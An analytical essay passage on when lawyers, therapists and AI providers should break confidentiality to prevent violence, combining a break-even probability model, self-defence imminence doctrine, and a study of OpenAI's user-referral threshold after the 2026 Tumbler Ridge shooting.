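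The patients in the experiments were imaginary. Slovic and Monahan suspected that clinicians would do worse with real patients, whose histories are rarely so clear, although meeting the patient might help. Their results also cast doubt on the earlier example of a lawyer who puts the chance of a shooting at 60 per cent. The lawyer might have said 30 per cent for the same client if asked differently.

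A professional's confidence does not guarantee an accurate assessment. *Risky Business* cites a study in which clinicians were generally confident in their assessments, but some results linked greater confidence to lower accuracy. Clinicians also have reasons to overstate a risk. They may face a lawsuit and hostile publicity if they call a patient safe and the patient kills someone, but few people will hear about a harmless patient they called dangerous.

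### From predicting violence to deciding whether to disclose

Most people in these studies were psychiatric patients or prisoners, and many had already been violent. In the studies of patients leaving secure hospitals, 88 per cent were men. Violence is much rarer among ordinary clients and therapy patients, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms if the tools worked no better for them. The American Psychiatric Association calculated the effect of such a difference for one common tool. Staff would have to detain five people to prevent one of them from being violent where 10 per cent of patients become violent, and fifteen where 3.6 per cent do.

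The tools also leave out much of what a professional would know when deciding whether to disclose. They mostly estimate whether someone will be violent to anybody, while a confidentiality problem often begins with a specific threat against a particular person. A patient who says he has bought a gun and will shoot his brother on Sunday has given his therapist better evidence than a general risk score could. But these studies do not measure how often people who make such threats act on them.

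Studies of actual disclosures are rare. One of them, *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute*, examined 229 notifications that mental health staff made under that law between 1987 and 1989. Psychiatrists made only 26 per cent of them, while social workers, nurses, counsellors and other staff without doctorates made 65 per cent. So the people who break confidences may have quite different training from the forensic specialists in Slovic and Monahan's second experiment. Counting notifications cannot show how many were false alarms. Researchers could find out only by leaving some potential victims without a warning, which would be indefensible.

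Many clinicians would reply that this research tests their ability to predict violence, which they rarely try to do. The American Psychiatric Association distinguishes predicting violence from managing the risk of it. A psychiatrist who is worried about a patient can change the treatment, arrange closer supervision and reassess the patient the next day. If the patient never attacks anyone, the psychiatrist doesn't need to know whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked.

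Ramesh and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which psychiatric wards had fewer violent incidents when staff used the Brøset checklist along with training and a plan for managing violence. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checklist, but it suggests that a prediction can be useful even when it is often wrong, if the response is mild and easy to reverse.

A nurse who worries needlessly about a patient can spend an extra ten minutes talking to him and do no harm, but a therapist who calls the police about a patient cannot take the call back, and the patient may never confide in anyone again. The therapist can manage the risk for a while without disclosing anything, by seeing the patient sooner or asking whether he still has the gun. Many lawyers can do less, because they cannot treat a client and may not see him again for weeks. A professional who has tried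 the milder steps, or has no time for them, still has to decide whether the danger is great enough to justify disclosure.

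## How should likelihood and timing be combined?

The worse a missed harm would be compared with a false alarm, the less likely the harm needs to be before disclosure makes sense. A professional can safely put off the decision only while there is still time to help.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the threat is real, B the harm that disclosure would avert if it is, and C the cost of a needless disclosure. Disclosure then has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The benefit is greater than the cost when

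p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. When B is 100, it is about 5 per cent (5/105) if C is 5 and about 33 per cent (50/150) if C is 50.

Doctors have used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the formula from Pauker and Kassirer's model as 1/(1 + B/H). H is the harm of treating a healthy patient, so it corresponds to C. B is the benefit of treating a sick patient, minus any harm the treatment does.

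B should also be a net figure when the question is whether to break a confidence, because disclosure harms dangerous clients as well as harmless ones. If both lose equally, a C of 50 reduces B from 100 to 50 and raises the break-even probability from 33 to 50 per cent. Someone who thinks that a person planning a killing has no claim to secrecy would not subtract this loss.

A fixed threshold such as "reasonably certain" cannot suit both a disclosure that does the client little harm and one that does him serious harm. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a client will shoot someone, for example, the lawyer could quietly ask the client's sister to take away his gun, or could report him to the police, who may arrest him.

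| | Asking the sister | Reporting to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if needless (C) | 5 | 50 |
| Break-even probability | 5% | 33% |
| Expected benefit minus cost at 20% | +16 | −20 |

If either step would prevent the shooting, the lawyer should speak to the sister but not to the police. A probability threshold of 33 per cent would rule out both steps, and a threshold of 5 per cent would permit both. A threshold of 90 per cent would match the break-even probability only if a needless disclosure did nine times as much harm as a successful one prevented.

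The formula also applies to the dam with a 2 per cent chance of failing above a town of 3,000 people. If one life counts as 100, B is about 300,000. Even if the harm from a needless warning counted as 1,000, the break-even probability would be about a third of one per cent. The dam's 2 per cent is well above that, so the lawyer should warn the town. An airline's safety files can still stay confidential if the regulator already has them, because B is small when disclosure would prevent little harm.

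B also depends on whether the listener will act. In the *Tarasoff* case, the psychologist alerted the campus police, who spoke to the patient but left him free, and he killed Tatiana Tarasoff two months later. *In Defense of Absolute Confidentiality* (Kipnis, 2003) traces the conventional view that doctors must sometimes break a confidence to this case. If a warning works only one time in four, B falls from 100 to 25, and the break-even probability for a disclosure that does 5 units of harm rises from 5 to 17 per cent.

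### When to wait

Pauker and Kassirer's formula applies when the doctor has no further test to run. A lawyer or therapist can often learn more by waiting, but risks waiting too long.

Let q be the chance that a week's inquiry would expose a false alarm, and h the chance that the week's delay would lose the opportunity to prevent a real harm. Assume that the professional will disclose at the end of the week unless the inquiry shows that the threat was empty. Waiting saves C whenever it exposes a false alarm, which has an expected value of q(1 − p)C. It loses B whenever a real harm becomes impossible to prevent, at an expected cost of hpB. Waiting is therefore better than disclosing now when

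q(1 − p)C > hpB

If p = 0.3, B = 100, C = 20 and q = 0.5, the break-even probability is 17 per cent, so disclosing now is better than never disclosing. But waiting a week is better still if h is below about 23 per cent, because the left-hand side is 7 and the right-hand side is 30h.

In a hundred such cases, 30 threats would be real and 70 empty. The inquiry would expose 35 of the empty ones, saving 35 × 20 = 700. If h were 10 per cent, three people would die because of the delay, a loss of 300, and waiting would be worthwhile. If h were 50 per cent, fifteen would die, a loss of 1,500, and it would not be. After the week, 30 real threats and 35 empty ones would remain, so the chance that any one of them was real would have risen from 30 to 46 per cent.

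This supports the dissenting judge in *McClure v. Thompson*, who thought the lawyer should have asked directly about the missing children. Asking would have kept h close to zero, so even a small chance of a useful answer would have justified it. When the professional has nothing more to learn, q is zero, and any risk of losing the opportunity is a reason to disclose at once.

### The last chance to prevent

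Timing matters only through h, which depends on how soon the last chance to prevent the harm will come. Neither formula includes the date of the harm itself.

Suppose a demolition contractor tells his lawyer on Thursday that on Monday his crew will pull down an old building without checking it for asbestos. Cancers caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear, but nobody can undo the exposure once people have breathed in the dust, so the last chance to prevent any deaths is before the demolition starts on Monday.

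The lawyer puts the chance that the dust will eventually kill somebody at 30 per cent, and B and C are again 100 and 20. Waiting a week would make h equal to 1, for an expected loss of 30, while even an inquiry certain to expose every false alarm would save only 14. But nothing would be lost if the inquiry ended by Sunday, so the lawyer should spend Friday asking for a survey of the building and, if the contractor refuses, call the safety regulator before the weekend ends.

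Suppose another client plans to shoot his brother at a family wedding in two months. The shooting would come decades before the cancers, but the lawyer has more time to prevent it. If the client is unlikely to act before the wedding and the police could easily find him, the lawyer can spend a week trying to change his mind with little risk.

The last chance to prevent a harm always comes before the harm, so it is near whenever the harm is imminent. It can also be near when the harm is distant, as with the asbestos or the early doses of arsenic.

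The last chance to prevent a harm is sometimes easier to date than the harm. The contractor knows when the demolition will start, though no doctor could say when a worker will fall ill. When violence has no known date, the last chance to prevent it can't be dated either, so the lawyer has to guess at h.

### Imminence and necessity in self-defence

Criminal lawyers have long argued over a similar problem. In most American states, people may use force in self-defence only if it is necessary and the attack is imminent. Some scholars think imminence matters only as evidence of necessity, because someone who still has time can usually run away or call the police. Others think it matters in itself.

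Paul Robinson, a law professor, imagined a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. The captive has a chance to kill the kidnapper and escape each morning, when the kidnapper brings food. Robinson argued that the captive need not wait until the kidnapper stands over him with a knife, because the right question is how soon the defender must respond. Rosen (1993) called imminence a "translator" of necessity in *On Self-Defense, Imminence, and Women Who Kill Their Batterers*. Ferzan quotes and disputes that passage in *Defending Imminence*.

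*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019) defends the same view as Rosen with cases in which death is two days away but the last chance to prevent it is now. In one, an astronaut is repairing the outside of a space station when a colleague moves to disconnect his tether. His suit holds two days of air, and nobody can rescue him once he drifts away. Allhoff thinks the astronaut may shoot the colleague before she disconnects it, even though his death is not imminent. *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement* (Christopher, 2022) adds that a right of self-defence has little point if it begins only when defence can no longer work.

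Under the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposed criminal laws, the test is whether force is "immediately necessary", not whether the attack is imminent. Under its official commentary, a person could use force against an attacker who is leaving to fetch reinforcements. Robinson worried that even this wording might make the captive wait until the morning of his execution. But under the waiting calculation, if the captive has nothing to gain from another day, he should take the first good chance, because the kidnapper might kill him early or stop coming.

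Ferzan replies that necessity leaves out what the other person has done. Suppose a man is having an affair with the wife of a hot-tempered friend who is quick with a gun. He expects the friend to kill him on finding out, and by then it will be too late to defend himself. If necessity were enough, he would be allowed to kill the friend now, even though the friend doesn't know about the affair and intends no harm. Ferzan argues that self-defence is a response to aggression, and that imminence marks the point when aggression has begun. Allhoff answers that the man could usually move away or ask the police for protection, but accepts that he may kill the friend if there is no other way to survive.

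Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, also defends the requirement, but argues that the attack must be imminent, not the harm. If someone is about to fire a painless ray gun that will kill you in ten years, the attack is imminent and you may defend yourself. The same reasoning applies to Allhoff's astronaut, since the colleague is about to disconnect the tether.

Steinhoff would still allow some force against people who are not yet attacking, but under stricter limits. He compares a man pointing a gun at you with a man asleep in bed who plans to murder you in two weeks. He thinks you need not take any extra risk to spare the gunman, but should accept a slightly higher risk to lock up the sleeping man instead of killing him. His reasons are that people abandon distant plans more often than attacks they have started, and that a defender who acts early may kill an innocent person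 by mistake.

The two sides differ less in practice than in theory. Allhoff thinks the best argument for keeping the imminence requirement is the practical one that it guards against people who are too quick to call force necessary. Ferzan concedes that the requirement is sometimes too strict. She would let an injured hiker in the desert stop a rival who has already tried to kill him and is now heading for the next water hole with rat poison.

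### From using force to breaking a confidence

The argument that people must be able to act while action still works applies fully to disclosure. Most arguments for requiring imminence apply less well, because disclosure does not kill anyone. In Ferzan's example, there is at first a 30 per cent chance that someone will try to kill you and a 70 per cent chance that defending yourself now will succeed. Later the two figures are reversed. She doubts that it is fair to act earlier when doing so trades the other person's life against yours.

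Extending her figures to a hundred such cases gives her doubt some support. Acting early would stop 21 of the 30 real attacks, but would use force against 70 people who would have done nothing. If the defenders wait, and the danger rises to 70 per cent in 43 cases and disappears in the rest, they stop nine attacks and use force against 13 harmless people. Acting early therefore saves twelve more lives and wrongs 57 more people. If acting means killing, that is a terrible exchange. If it means reporting someone to the police, and the loss of a life still counts as 100 units of harm, acting early is better as long as a needless report does less than about 21 units of harm.

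The imminence requirement in self-defence also has a political justification. The law professor George Fletcher, whose view Ferzan describes, argues that citizens may use force only when the police can no longer step in. Disclosure brings the police in, so Fletcher's argument is a reason to allow it earlier than force. In *Ha v. State*, an Alaska case that Allhoff discusses, a man shot an enemy in the back the morning after a death threat, and the court rejected his self-defence claim because the danger was not imminent. Allhoff thinks the claim also failed because the man could have gone to the police. A rule that kept a lawyer from reporting such a threat until it was imminent would block the step that makes early violence unnecessary.

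The effect of waiting is also different. Jeremy Horder, another scholar quoted by Ferzan, points out that a strict imminence rule shifts risk onto the defender, who may lose the chance to strike first. The defender at least knows about the danger, but when a lawyer waits, the risk falls on someone who may not know to take precautions.

Ferzan's concern about people who have done nothing applies to some disclosures. Suppose a therapist learns that a patient's wife is about to leave him, and expects him to become violent when he finds out. The patient has not threatened anyone or even thought of doing so. Reporting him to the police would treat him as a suspect because of a prediction about his character, and that is a reason to speak to the wife instead. The concern does not apply when nobody is an aggressor, as when a plaintiff has a fatal condition that only the other side's doctor has noticed.

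Steinhoff's comparison suggests that a professional with more time should accept a little more risk to take a milder step. The lawyer in the wedding case could first try persuasion, even if it is slightly less likely to work than calling the police.

### Comparing a death with a broken confidence

The formulas require B and C to be in the same units, and there is no agreed way to compare a death with an arrest or an abandoned course of therapy. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so two patients with the same test results can reasonably choose differently. In medicine the same person usually bears both harms, but in disclosure the client bears C and somebody else bears B, so neither can settle the weight for both.

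Rough values are still useful, because only the ratio of C to B matters. If B is 100 and a lawyer cannot decide whether C is 5 or 20, the break-even probability is between 5 and 17 per cent. The lawyer can disclose at an estimated probability of 30 per cent without deciding which value of C is right, though that estimate may be badly wrong. The break-even probability exceeds 50 per cent only if C is greater than B. Anyone who wants a stricter trigger than "more likely than not" must therefore think that a needless disclosure is worse than the harm a successful one prevents, or count harms outside the case.

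### Candour lost outside the case

The main harm outside the individual case is lost candour among future patients. Let D be the average harm of this kind per disclosure. It arises whether or not the threat was real, so the break-even probability becomes (C + D)/(C + B). With B = 100 and C = 5, a D of 10 raises this probability from 5 to 14 per cent, and a D of 50 raises it to 52 per cent. If D is as large as B, disclosure is never worthwhile.

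Kipnis argues for that extreme in medicine. He considers dangerous patients who know that their doctor will report threats. The doctor can ask those who do not mind a report for permission, so no exception to confidentiality is needed for them. Those who do mind will say nothing, so the doctor will have nothing to report and no chance to persuade them to give up a weapon or enter hospital. On this argument, a duty to report protects nobody and leaves some victims worse off.

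But some patients fit neither description. A patient may blurt out a plan in anger without thinking about the rule, or may half want to be stopped and still refuse permission. An exception can protect the people these patients threaten. Whether it saves lives overall depends on how many patients are like this and how many stay silent, and the few studies of candour have not settled that.

Lost candour is also easy to overlook case by case. One quiet disclosure will hardly affect what other patients say, so a therapist who considers only the present case will put D close to zero every time. If every therapist does this, patients will eventually notice and confide less. The people who write the rule can better account for this loss, because patients respond to what therapists generally do.

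### Confidentiality as a promise

Some people object to any weighing of likelihood and timing, because a client who is told "this stays between us" has received a promise, and a promise means little if the lawyer keeps it only when the weighing supports doing so. Kipnis calls broad assurances of confidentiality "fraudulent" if the profession accepts that it must sometimes break them. He compares doctors with journalists who go to jail rather than name a source.

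This is a good objection to hidden exceptions but a weaker one to announced exceptions, because a lawyer who explains the exception at the first meeting breaks no promise by using it. Kipnis agrees that doctors who will report threats must tell patients in advance what they will report and to whom. His case against having any exception then depends mostly on lost candour. That is an argument about consequences, so it would support exceptions if they saved lives overall.

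A lawyer who has promised complete secrecy is in a harder position. Breaking the promise wrongs the client, even if the client is dangerous. But the person in danger never agreed to die so that the promise could be kept. Most people would break a promise to a friend to save a stranger from drowning, and would think they owed the friend an explanation afterwards. Kipnis thinks professionals are different, because they must sometimes knowingly allow a harm so that their profession can prevent more harm overall. He writes that a doctor who stays silent for this reason may feel guilty but has done nothing wrong.

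The need to warn clients also limits how closely a rule can follow the formulas. Few clients could work out from C/(C + B) what their lawyer will keep secret, but clients could understand a lawyer who said, "I will speak up if someone's life is in real danger and it would be too late to help if I waited."

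## What happened when an AI company required imminent risk?

In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, closed the account of a user whose conversations had broken its rules on violence. It did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police or another authority, but it has kept the word "imminent".

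### The decision in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence sixteen days after the shooting. An automated system had flagged the user's account and sent it to human reviewers. After their review, OpenAI concluded that the user had broken its usage policy but that the account did not warrant a referral.

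These two questions need different evidence because a company can ban a user for what they have already written, while a referral depends on what they may do next. Somebody who types violent fantasies every night may break the policy without being a danger to anyone.

After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had used a second account and gave that account to the police. Its existing system for recognising banned users who return had not linked the two accounts.

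Nobody outside the company and the investigation can judge whether the conversations pointed to a likely attack, an imminent one, both or neither. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that neither the user's messages nor ChatGPT's replies had become public, and that OpenAI had turned down the provincial government's request for them.

### What British Columbia alleges

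British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. According to Weichel, the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account, and that the company's leadership refused. No court has tested this allegation, and OpenAI did not address it in its short public reply, in which it expressed sympathy and committed to working with the authorities.

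If the allegation is true, the wording of the threshold did not decide the outcome, because reviewers and managers had the same conversations and the same criteria and reached opposite conclusions. They may have disagreed about what "imminent" means, or the reviewers may have thought the case serious enough to refer regardless of the criteria. If the allegation is false, and everyone at the company agreed that no attack was near, the threshold better explains the company's silence. O'Leary wrote that "we did not identify" such planning, which fits both versions, because "we" could mean the reviewers or the people who overruled them.

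Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, told reporters that the conversation was so alarming that it triggered an internal review. But human review normally follows an automated flag, so the review is evidence only that software flagged the conversation.

The province also argues that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. Whether it would have depends on what officers could have found and done more than seven months before the attack. In the *Tarasoff* case, a call to the police did not prevent the killing. The Tumbler Ridge deaths count as a missed harm only if the police would have acted more effectively than they did in *Tarasoff*.

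### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how a conversation can lead to a call to the police.

| Step | Who or what decides | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifiers, other AI models, blocklists and similar tools | Whether to flag an account or conversation |
| First review | Trained staff | Whether the user broke the rules or may carry out violence, or whether the risk is low |
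| Investigation | Staff using structured criteria | How high the overall risk is |
| Referral | Staff, with mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases | Whether there is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |

At the first review, staff read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can ban the user at that point, and the user can appeal. Only some cases go on to the more detailed investigation.

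The company assesses likelihood and timing at different steps. The investigation measures the overall level of risk, which could be high even if nothing suggests when the user will act. The referral step then requires that the risk be imminent. A user who is very likely to attack somebody next year could therefore reach the last step and not be referred. The policy does not list the structured criteria or specify what level of risk is high enough. Even if the company published a score, readers could learn little from it without data on its calibration.

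"Credible" also requires some likelihood, but not much. People take a bomb threat seriously if the caller sounds as if he might mean it, even if they think an explosion is unlikely. The belief standard is equally loose, since conversations need only "indicate" the risk. Unlike the lawyers' rule, the policy has no necessity requirement, so reviewers don't have to consider whether something milder than a referral might work.

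OpenAI uses a milder disclosure for some teenagers. Since July 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if the company deactivates the teenager's account over violence. The alert doesn't depend on an attack being imminent. A message to a parent, like a quiet word with a client's sister, makes sense at a lower probability of violence than a report to the police. For adults, the April policy promised a "trusted contact" whom the company could notify, but the user chooses the contact, and the feature is for users who need support rather than those who may hurt someone else.

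### What changed in February 2026

OpenAI's new criteria are "more flexible", according to O'Leary. Reviewers may find a potential risk of imminent violence even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under these criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

The letter does not say that the old criteria required all three details, but the change suggests that reviewers had relied heavily on them. Only one of the three concerns time. A user who names a school and describes a gun makes an attack seem more likely but gives no clue to its date. Nor does leaving out the details show that a user is harmless, since someone who wants help with one part of a plan has no reason to explain the rest. A reviewer who reads the conversation later can't ask questions, whereas a lawyer whose client mentions a plan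 to kill someone can ask when it will happen.

OpenAI had begun this work before the shooting. The letter says that the company brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", but doesn't say when the new version took effect. If it took effect before 10 February, OpenAI already had on file an account that it should have referred under the rules then in force.

The promise covers accounts that the company discovers now, but the letter doesn't mention rechecking accounts it had banned earlier. Rechecking them would have been worthwhile, because a lower threshold applies equally to someone whom reviewers considered last summer, if that person may still be dangerous. A provider could start with the cases that reached detailed investigation and narrowly missed referral, which would be far fewer than all its bans for violence.

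### Is it still a timing trigger?

OpenAI has kept "imminent" in every description of its threshold, but has attached it to different nouns.

| Where the wording appears | Wording | What is imminent |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, on the June 2025 decision | "credible and imminent planning" | Planning |
| February 2026, on the revised criteria | "imminent and credible risk" | Risk |
| April 2026, on when the company notifies police | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Risk |
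| April 2026, on users who leave out details | "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" | Violence |

"Imminent planning" is an odd phrase, because a person is either planning an attack or not. OpenAI presumably meant planning for an attack that would happen soon. "Imminent risk" is looser, because a risk can exist now even if the injury would come much later. The US Supreme Court read similar words in the federal waste statute this way. "Imminent violence" is the strictest of the three about timing, because the violence itself must be near.

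On the strictest reading, the February change lets reviewers conclude that an attack is near without a stated date, but they must still conclude that it is near. OpenAI would then refer a user who has a small but believable chance of attacking this week, but not one who will probably attack next year.

The company's statement about the June account is hard to reconcile with that reading, because the attack came more than seven months after the ban. Perhaps the user seemed ready to act in June and then put it off, and a reviewer could reasonably have thought the violence imminent. Otherwise, OpenAI is now willing to refer a dangerous user without knowing when an attack will come. "Imminent" would then mean little more than "present", and the threshold would resemble the "present and substantial threat" in the comment to the lawyers' rule.

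In practice, the new criteria probably work more like a probability trigger than their wording suggests. Researchers have found little evidence that anyone outside a hospital can tell when a person will become violent, and a reviewer has even less information about timing if the user hasn't stated a date. The reviewer can still judge how dangerous the user seems, and is likely to call the risk imminent when the danger seems great.

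OpenAI also made its claim that it would now refer the June account with the benefit of hindsight. After eight deaths, a company would find it very hard to say it would stay silent again. A threshold low enough to include that account would also include others like it. Most of their owners may never hurt anyone, and the letter doesn't include an estimate of how many such accounts there are.

American law may require the company to consider timing. If the Stored Communications Act covers conversations with a chatbot, OpenAI needs a good-faith belief that an emergency requires disclosure "without delay", even if the attack is some way off.

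### Deciding on the day of a ban

Requiring imminent risk suits a professional who will keep seeing the client. A therapist who decides on Monday that an attack is not yet imminent can ask again on Thursday. A provider that bans a user loses most of its chance to learn more, unless it recognises the same person on another account, so it may never be able to judge whether an attack that was not imminent on the day of the ban has become so.

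Suppose a provider bans a hundred users for violent conversations, and five of them will attack somebody during the following year, on dates spread evenly across it. If "imminent" means within a week, there is only about a one in ten chance that any of the five will attack within a week of being banned. Even a reviewer who knew every date in advance would therefore probably refer nobody, because reviewers apply the test only once, at the time of the ban, when the attacks are probably all more than a week away.

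The provider can learn little after a ban, so it should decide at once by comparing the likelihood of an attack with the break-even probability.

Whether the provider should report all hundred banned users depends on how much harm a needless referral does. Each user has a 5 per cent chance of attacking. If the harm is small enough that the break-even probability is also about 5 per cent, reporting and staying silent are about equally good. If the harm is large enough to raise the break-even probability to 33 per cent, the provider should report none of them, unless it can tell which ones are dangerous.

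A provider could leave the account open and keep watching, which would give it evidence for applying a timing trigger. But it would then be serving a person it suspected of planning violence, and secretly monitoring that person for the police. A temporary pause is a possible compromise. Constantin described two of the measures OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. One lets ChatGPT end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and the other lets the company pause an account after several such endings. If the user comes back after a pause, reviewers get new evidence of whether the fixation has passed or grown.

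### More than 200 referrals

The October announcement also gave the first figure for how often OpenAI contacts the authorities. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, quotes the company as saying it made more than 200 referrals between July and September. The stated purpose had not changed. IT之家's *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the announcement, lists reports of imminent threats of violence as part of the company's routine work.

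The total averages a little over two referrals a day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so referrals affected roughly one user in a million, or fewer, over the three months. The rate could be this low because the threshold was high, because automated systems missed dangerous conversations, or because few users plan violence.

OpenAI published no earlier total for comparison, so we can't tell from the figure whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. Rijo notes that the company also didn't say which countries received them, how many concerned threats against specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. Without data on outcomes, nobody can estimate the share that were false alarms.

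Arrests alone would not settle that question, because police may arrest someone who would never have acted, or speak to a dangerous person and find too little evidence for a charge. It would help to know how often officers found a weapon or other signs of preparation that the conversation had not revealed. Referral figures leave out cases like the one in June 2025, so to find missed harms, OpenAI would also have to follow the users it investigated but did not refer, and check how many later appeared in reports of violence.

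OpenAI claims that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as support, one about an arrest in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Two cases picked by the company can't show how often its referrals prevent violence.

More data may come in early 2027, when OpenAI has promised to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports, covering July to December 2026. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but, according to Rijo, has not listed which metrics it will report, so it could publish another total without outcomes.

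### The arrest in Espírito Santo

In the Brazilian case, police accuse a 36-year-old farm worker from São Gabriel da Palha, in the state of Espírito Santo, of using ChatGPT to plan the killing of his eight-year-old son. Cruz's *Suspeito é preso por usar ChatGPT para planejar morte do filho* (2026) reports that the case reached the police through OpenAI and the FBI. Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026) adds that the FBI alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, that the state's cybercrime police arrested him, and that the alleged motive was to avoid paying child support.

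Reports differ on his other alleged targets. *Como a IA ajudou a prender um pai* (Coutinho, 2026) mentions schools and churches, while a later report that Rijo describes mentions police officers and says he had discussed his plans for two months. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

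Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* dates the father's arrest to Friday 19 June, one day before he allegedly meant to kill his son. If that is right, the attack was imminent and the police still had time to stop it.

But the warning had to pass from OpenAI to the FBI, then to a ministry in Brasília, and then to police in another state. If those steps took five days, a referral made four days before the planned killing would have arrived too late, even though most people would call an attack four days away imminent. A provider that reports through several agencies therefore has to report earlier to prevent a harm than a local therapist who can call the nearest police station. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised to set up with Canadian police would shorten this delay in Canada.

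When OpenAI made the referral during the two months matters more than when the arrest happened. If the evidence was strong in the first weeks and the company waited for the date to approach, it put the boy in needless danger. But if the man revealed his intentions or the date only near the end, an earlier referral might have been based on little more than angry remarks.

The arrest is also weak evidence about the effect of the February change, because the older criteria might well have led to the same referral. According to police, there was a named victim and a date, so reviewers looking for a target, means and timing would have found at least two of the three. A better test of the new criteria would be a case in which the user gave no such details and police found the danger was real.

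It is also unclear whether the police prevented a killing. Neither the man's arrest nor his release shows whether he would have acted, though the conditions of his release suggest that the authorities still saw some risk to his son. If he did not intend to kill anyone, the referral led to his losing 54 days of freedom and contact with his child, which is much worse than a visit from a police officer. OpenAI could not control how the authorities would respond, yet their response largely determined how much harm a mistaken referral would do.

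His lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's queries, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the preceding reply, it may be impossible to tell whether a sentence about killing a child is part of a plan, the next line of a story, or an answer to something ChatGPT had just asked. Handing over less of a conversation usually protects a user's privacy, but if the lawyer is right, in this case it could also have removed evidence in the man's favour.

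### Other providers' thresholds

Other large providers have published vaguer thresholds, with little or nothing about timing. As of 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy let the company disclose personal data when it decided this was necessary to protect someone's health and safety. Google's policy on government requests let the company give information to an agency in an emergency if it reasonably believed it could prevent death or serious physical harm. Meta's rules for Facebook described working with police when the company saw a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety.

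None of these policies would have stopped a company from reporting the Tumbler Ridge user merely because the attack was months away, but they would not have required a report either. Anthropic's and Google's wording permits disclosure, like the "may" in the American Bar Association's rule, and Google's emergency policy covers requests from the authorities, not reports that the company volunteers. The April policy states that OpenAI notifies the police when its threshold is met, which is closer to the "shall" in Illinois.

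A policy that lets a company disclose whatever is necessary for safety avoids some mistakes caused by the word "imminent", but users can't tell from it whether a violent outburst will lead to a ban, a call to the police or nothing. OpenAI's users have a somewhat better idea, though the flexible criteria have made its threshold less predictable too.

### What the lawsuits could decide

British Columbia joined many other plaintiffs. Victims and families had already sued in California, and in early September witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

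OpenAI asked the court in mid-September to dismiss dozens of the claims. It argued that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are, and that they involve local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Sharma answered that the decision not to report the user took place in the United States. The dispute is about where to hold the trial, so if OpenAI wins, the California court will not rule on whether the company's threshold was reasonable.

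A court that did reach the question would not have to define OpenAI's duty by the company's own threshold. OpenAI could have followed its criteria exactly and still been negligent if a reasonable company would have used different ones. The unpublished conversations would show whether the June account is closer to *Tarasoff*, which involved a threat against a particular woman, or to *Hawkins v. King County*, where the lawyer had only general warnings about his client.

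The date when OpenAI loosened its criteria could also matter at a trial. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, so that defendants are not afraid to improve. The rule doesn't cover earlier improvements. If the looser criteria took effect before 10 February 2026, the families could try to use them as evidence that OpenAI already considered its old threshold too strict but still hadn't reported the account it had banned in June.

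## What can an AI system tell from a conversation it cannot check?

A lawyer or therapist who hears a threat usually knows much more about the person making it than OpenAI's reviewers knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that threat assessors look at psychiatric history, criminal history and access to weapons as well as at what someone says. Local police knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in the house, but OpenAI had only the chats.

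| | A lawyer or therapist usually has | An AI system usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real name, and often an address | An account, which several people may share |
| History | Earlier meetings, records, sometimes relatives to ask | Earlier chats, if the provider keeps them |
| Demeanour | A face and a voice, signs of drink or agitation | Typed words |
| Colleagues | Someone to consult who may know similar clients | Human reviewers, who read the same text |
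| Time to inquire | Another appointment, or a telephone call | A chance to ask at once, until the user closes the window |

The model may have access only to the current conversation, while the provider can look up the account's earlier chats and flags.

Unlike a human counsellor, an AI system can read thousands of messages without tiring, and it works the same way at any hour. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, studied 100 young users of a German crisis text line. Those whom experts rated at very high risk of suicide had typically sent 370 messages over 33 sessions. A counsellor new to the case would need hours to read them all, but a current model can read them in moments and compare new messages with those from months earlier.

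Even a complete transcript can lack relevant facts. The experts' 16-item checklist includes terminal illness, previous suicide attempts and a family history of suicide, which appear in the transcript only if the user has mentioned them.

### Fiction, jokes, tests and false accusations

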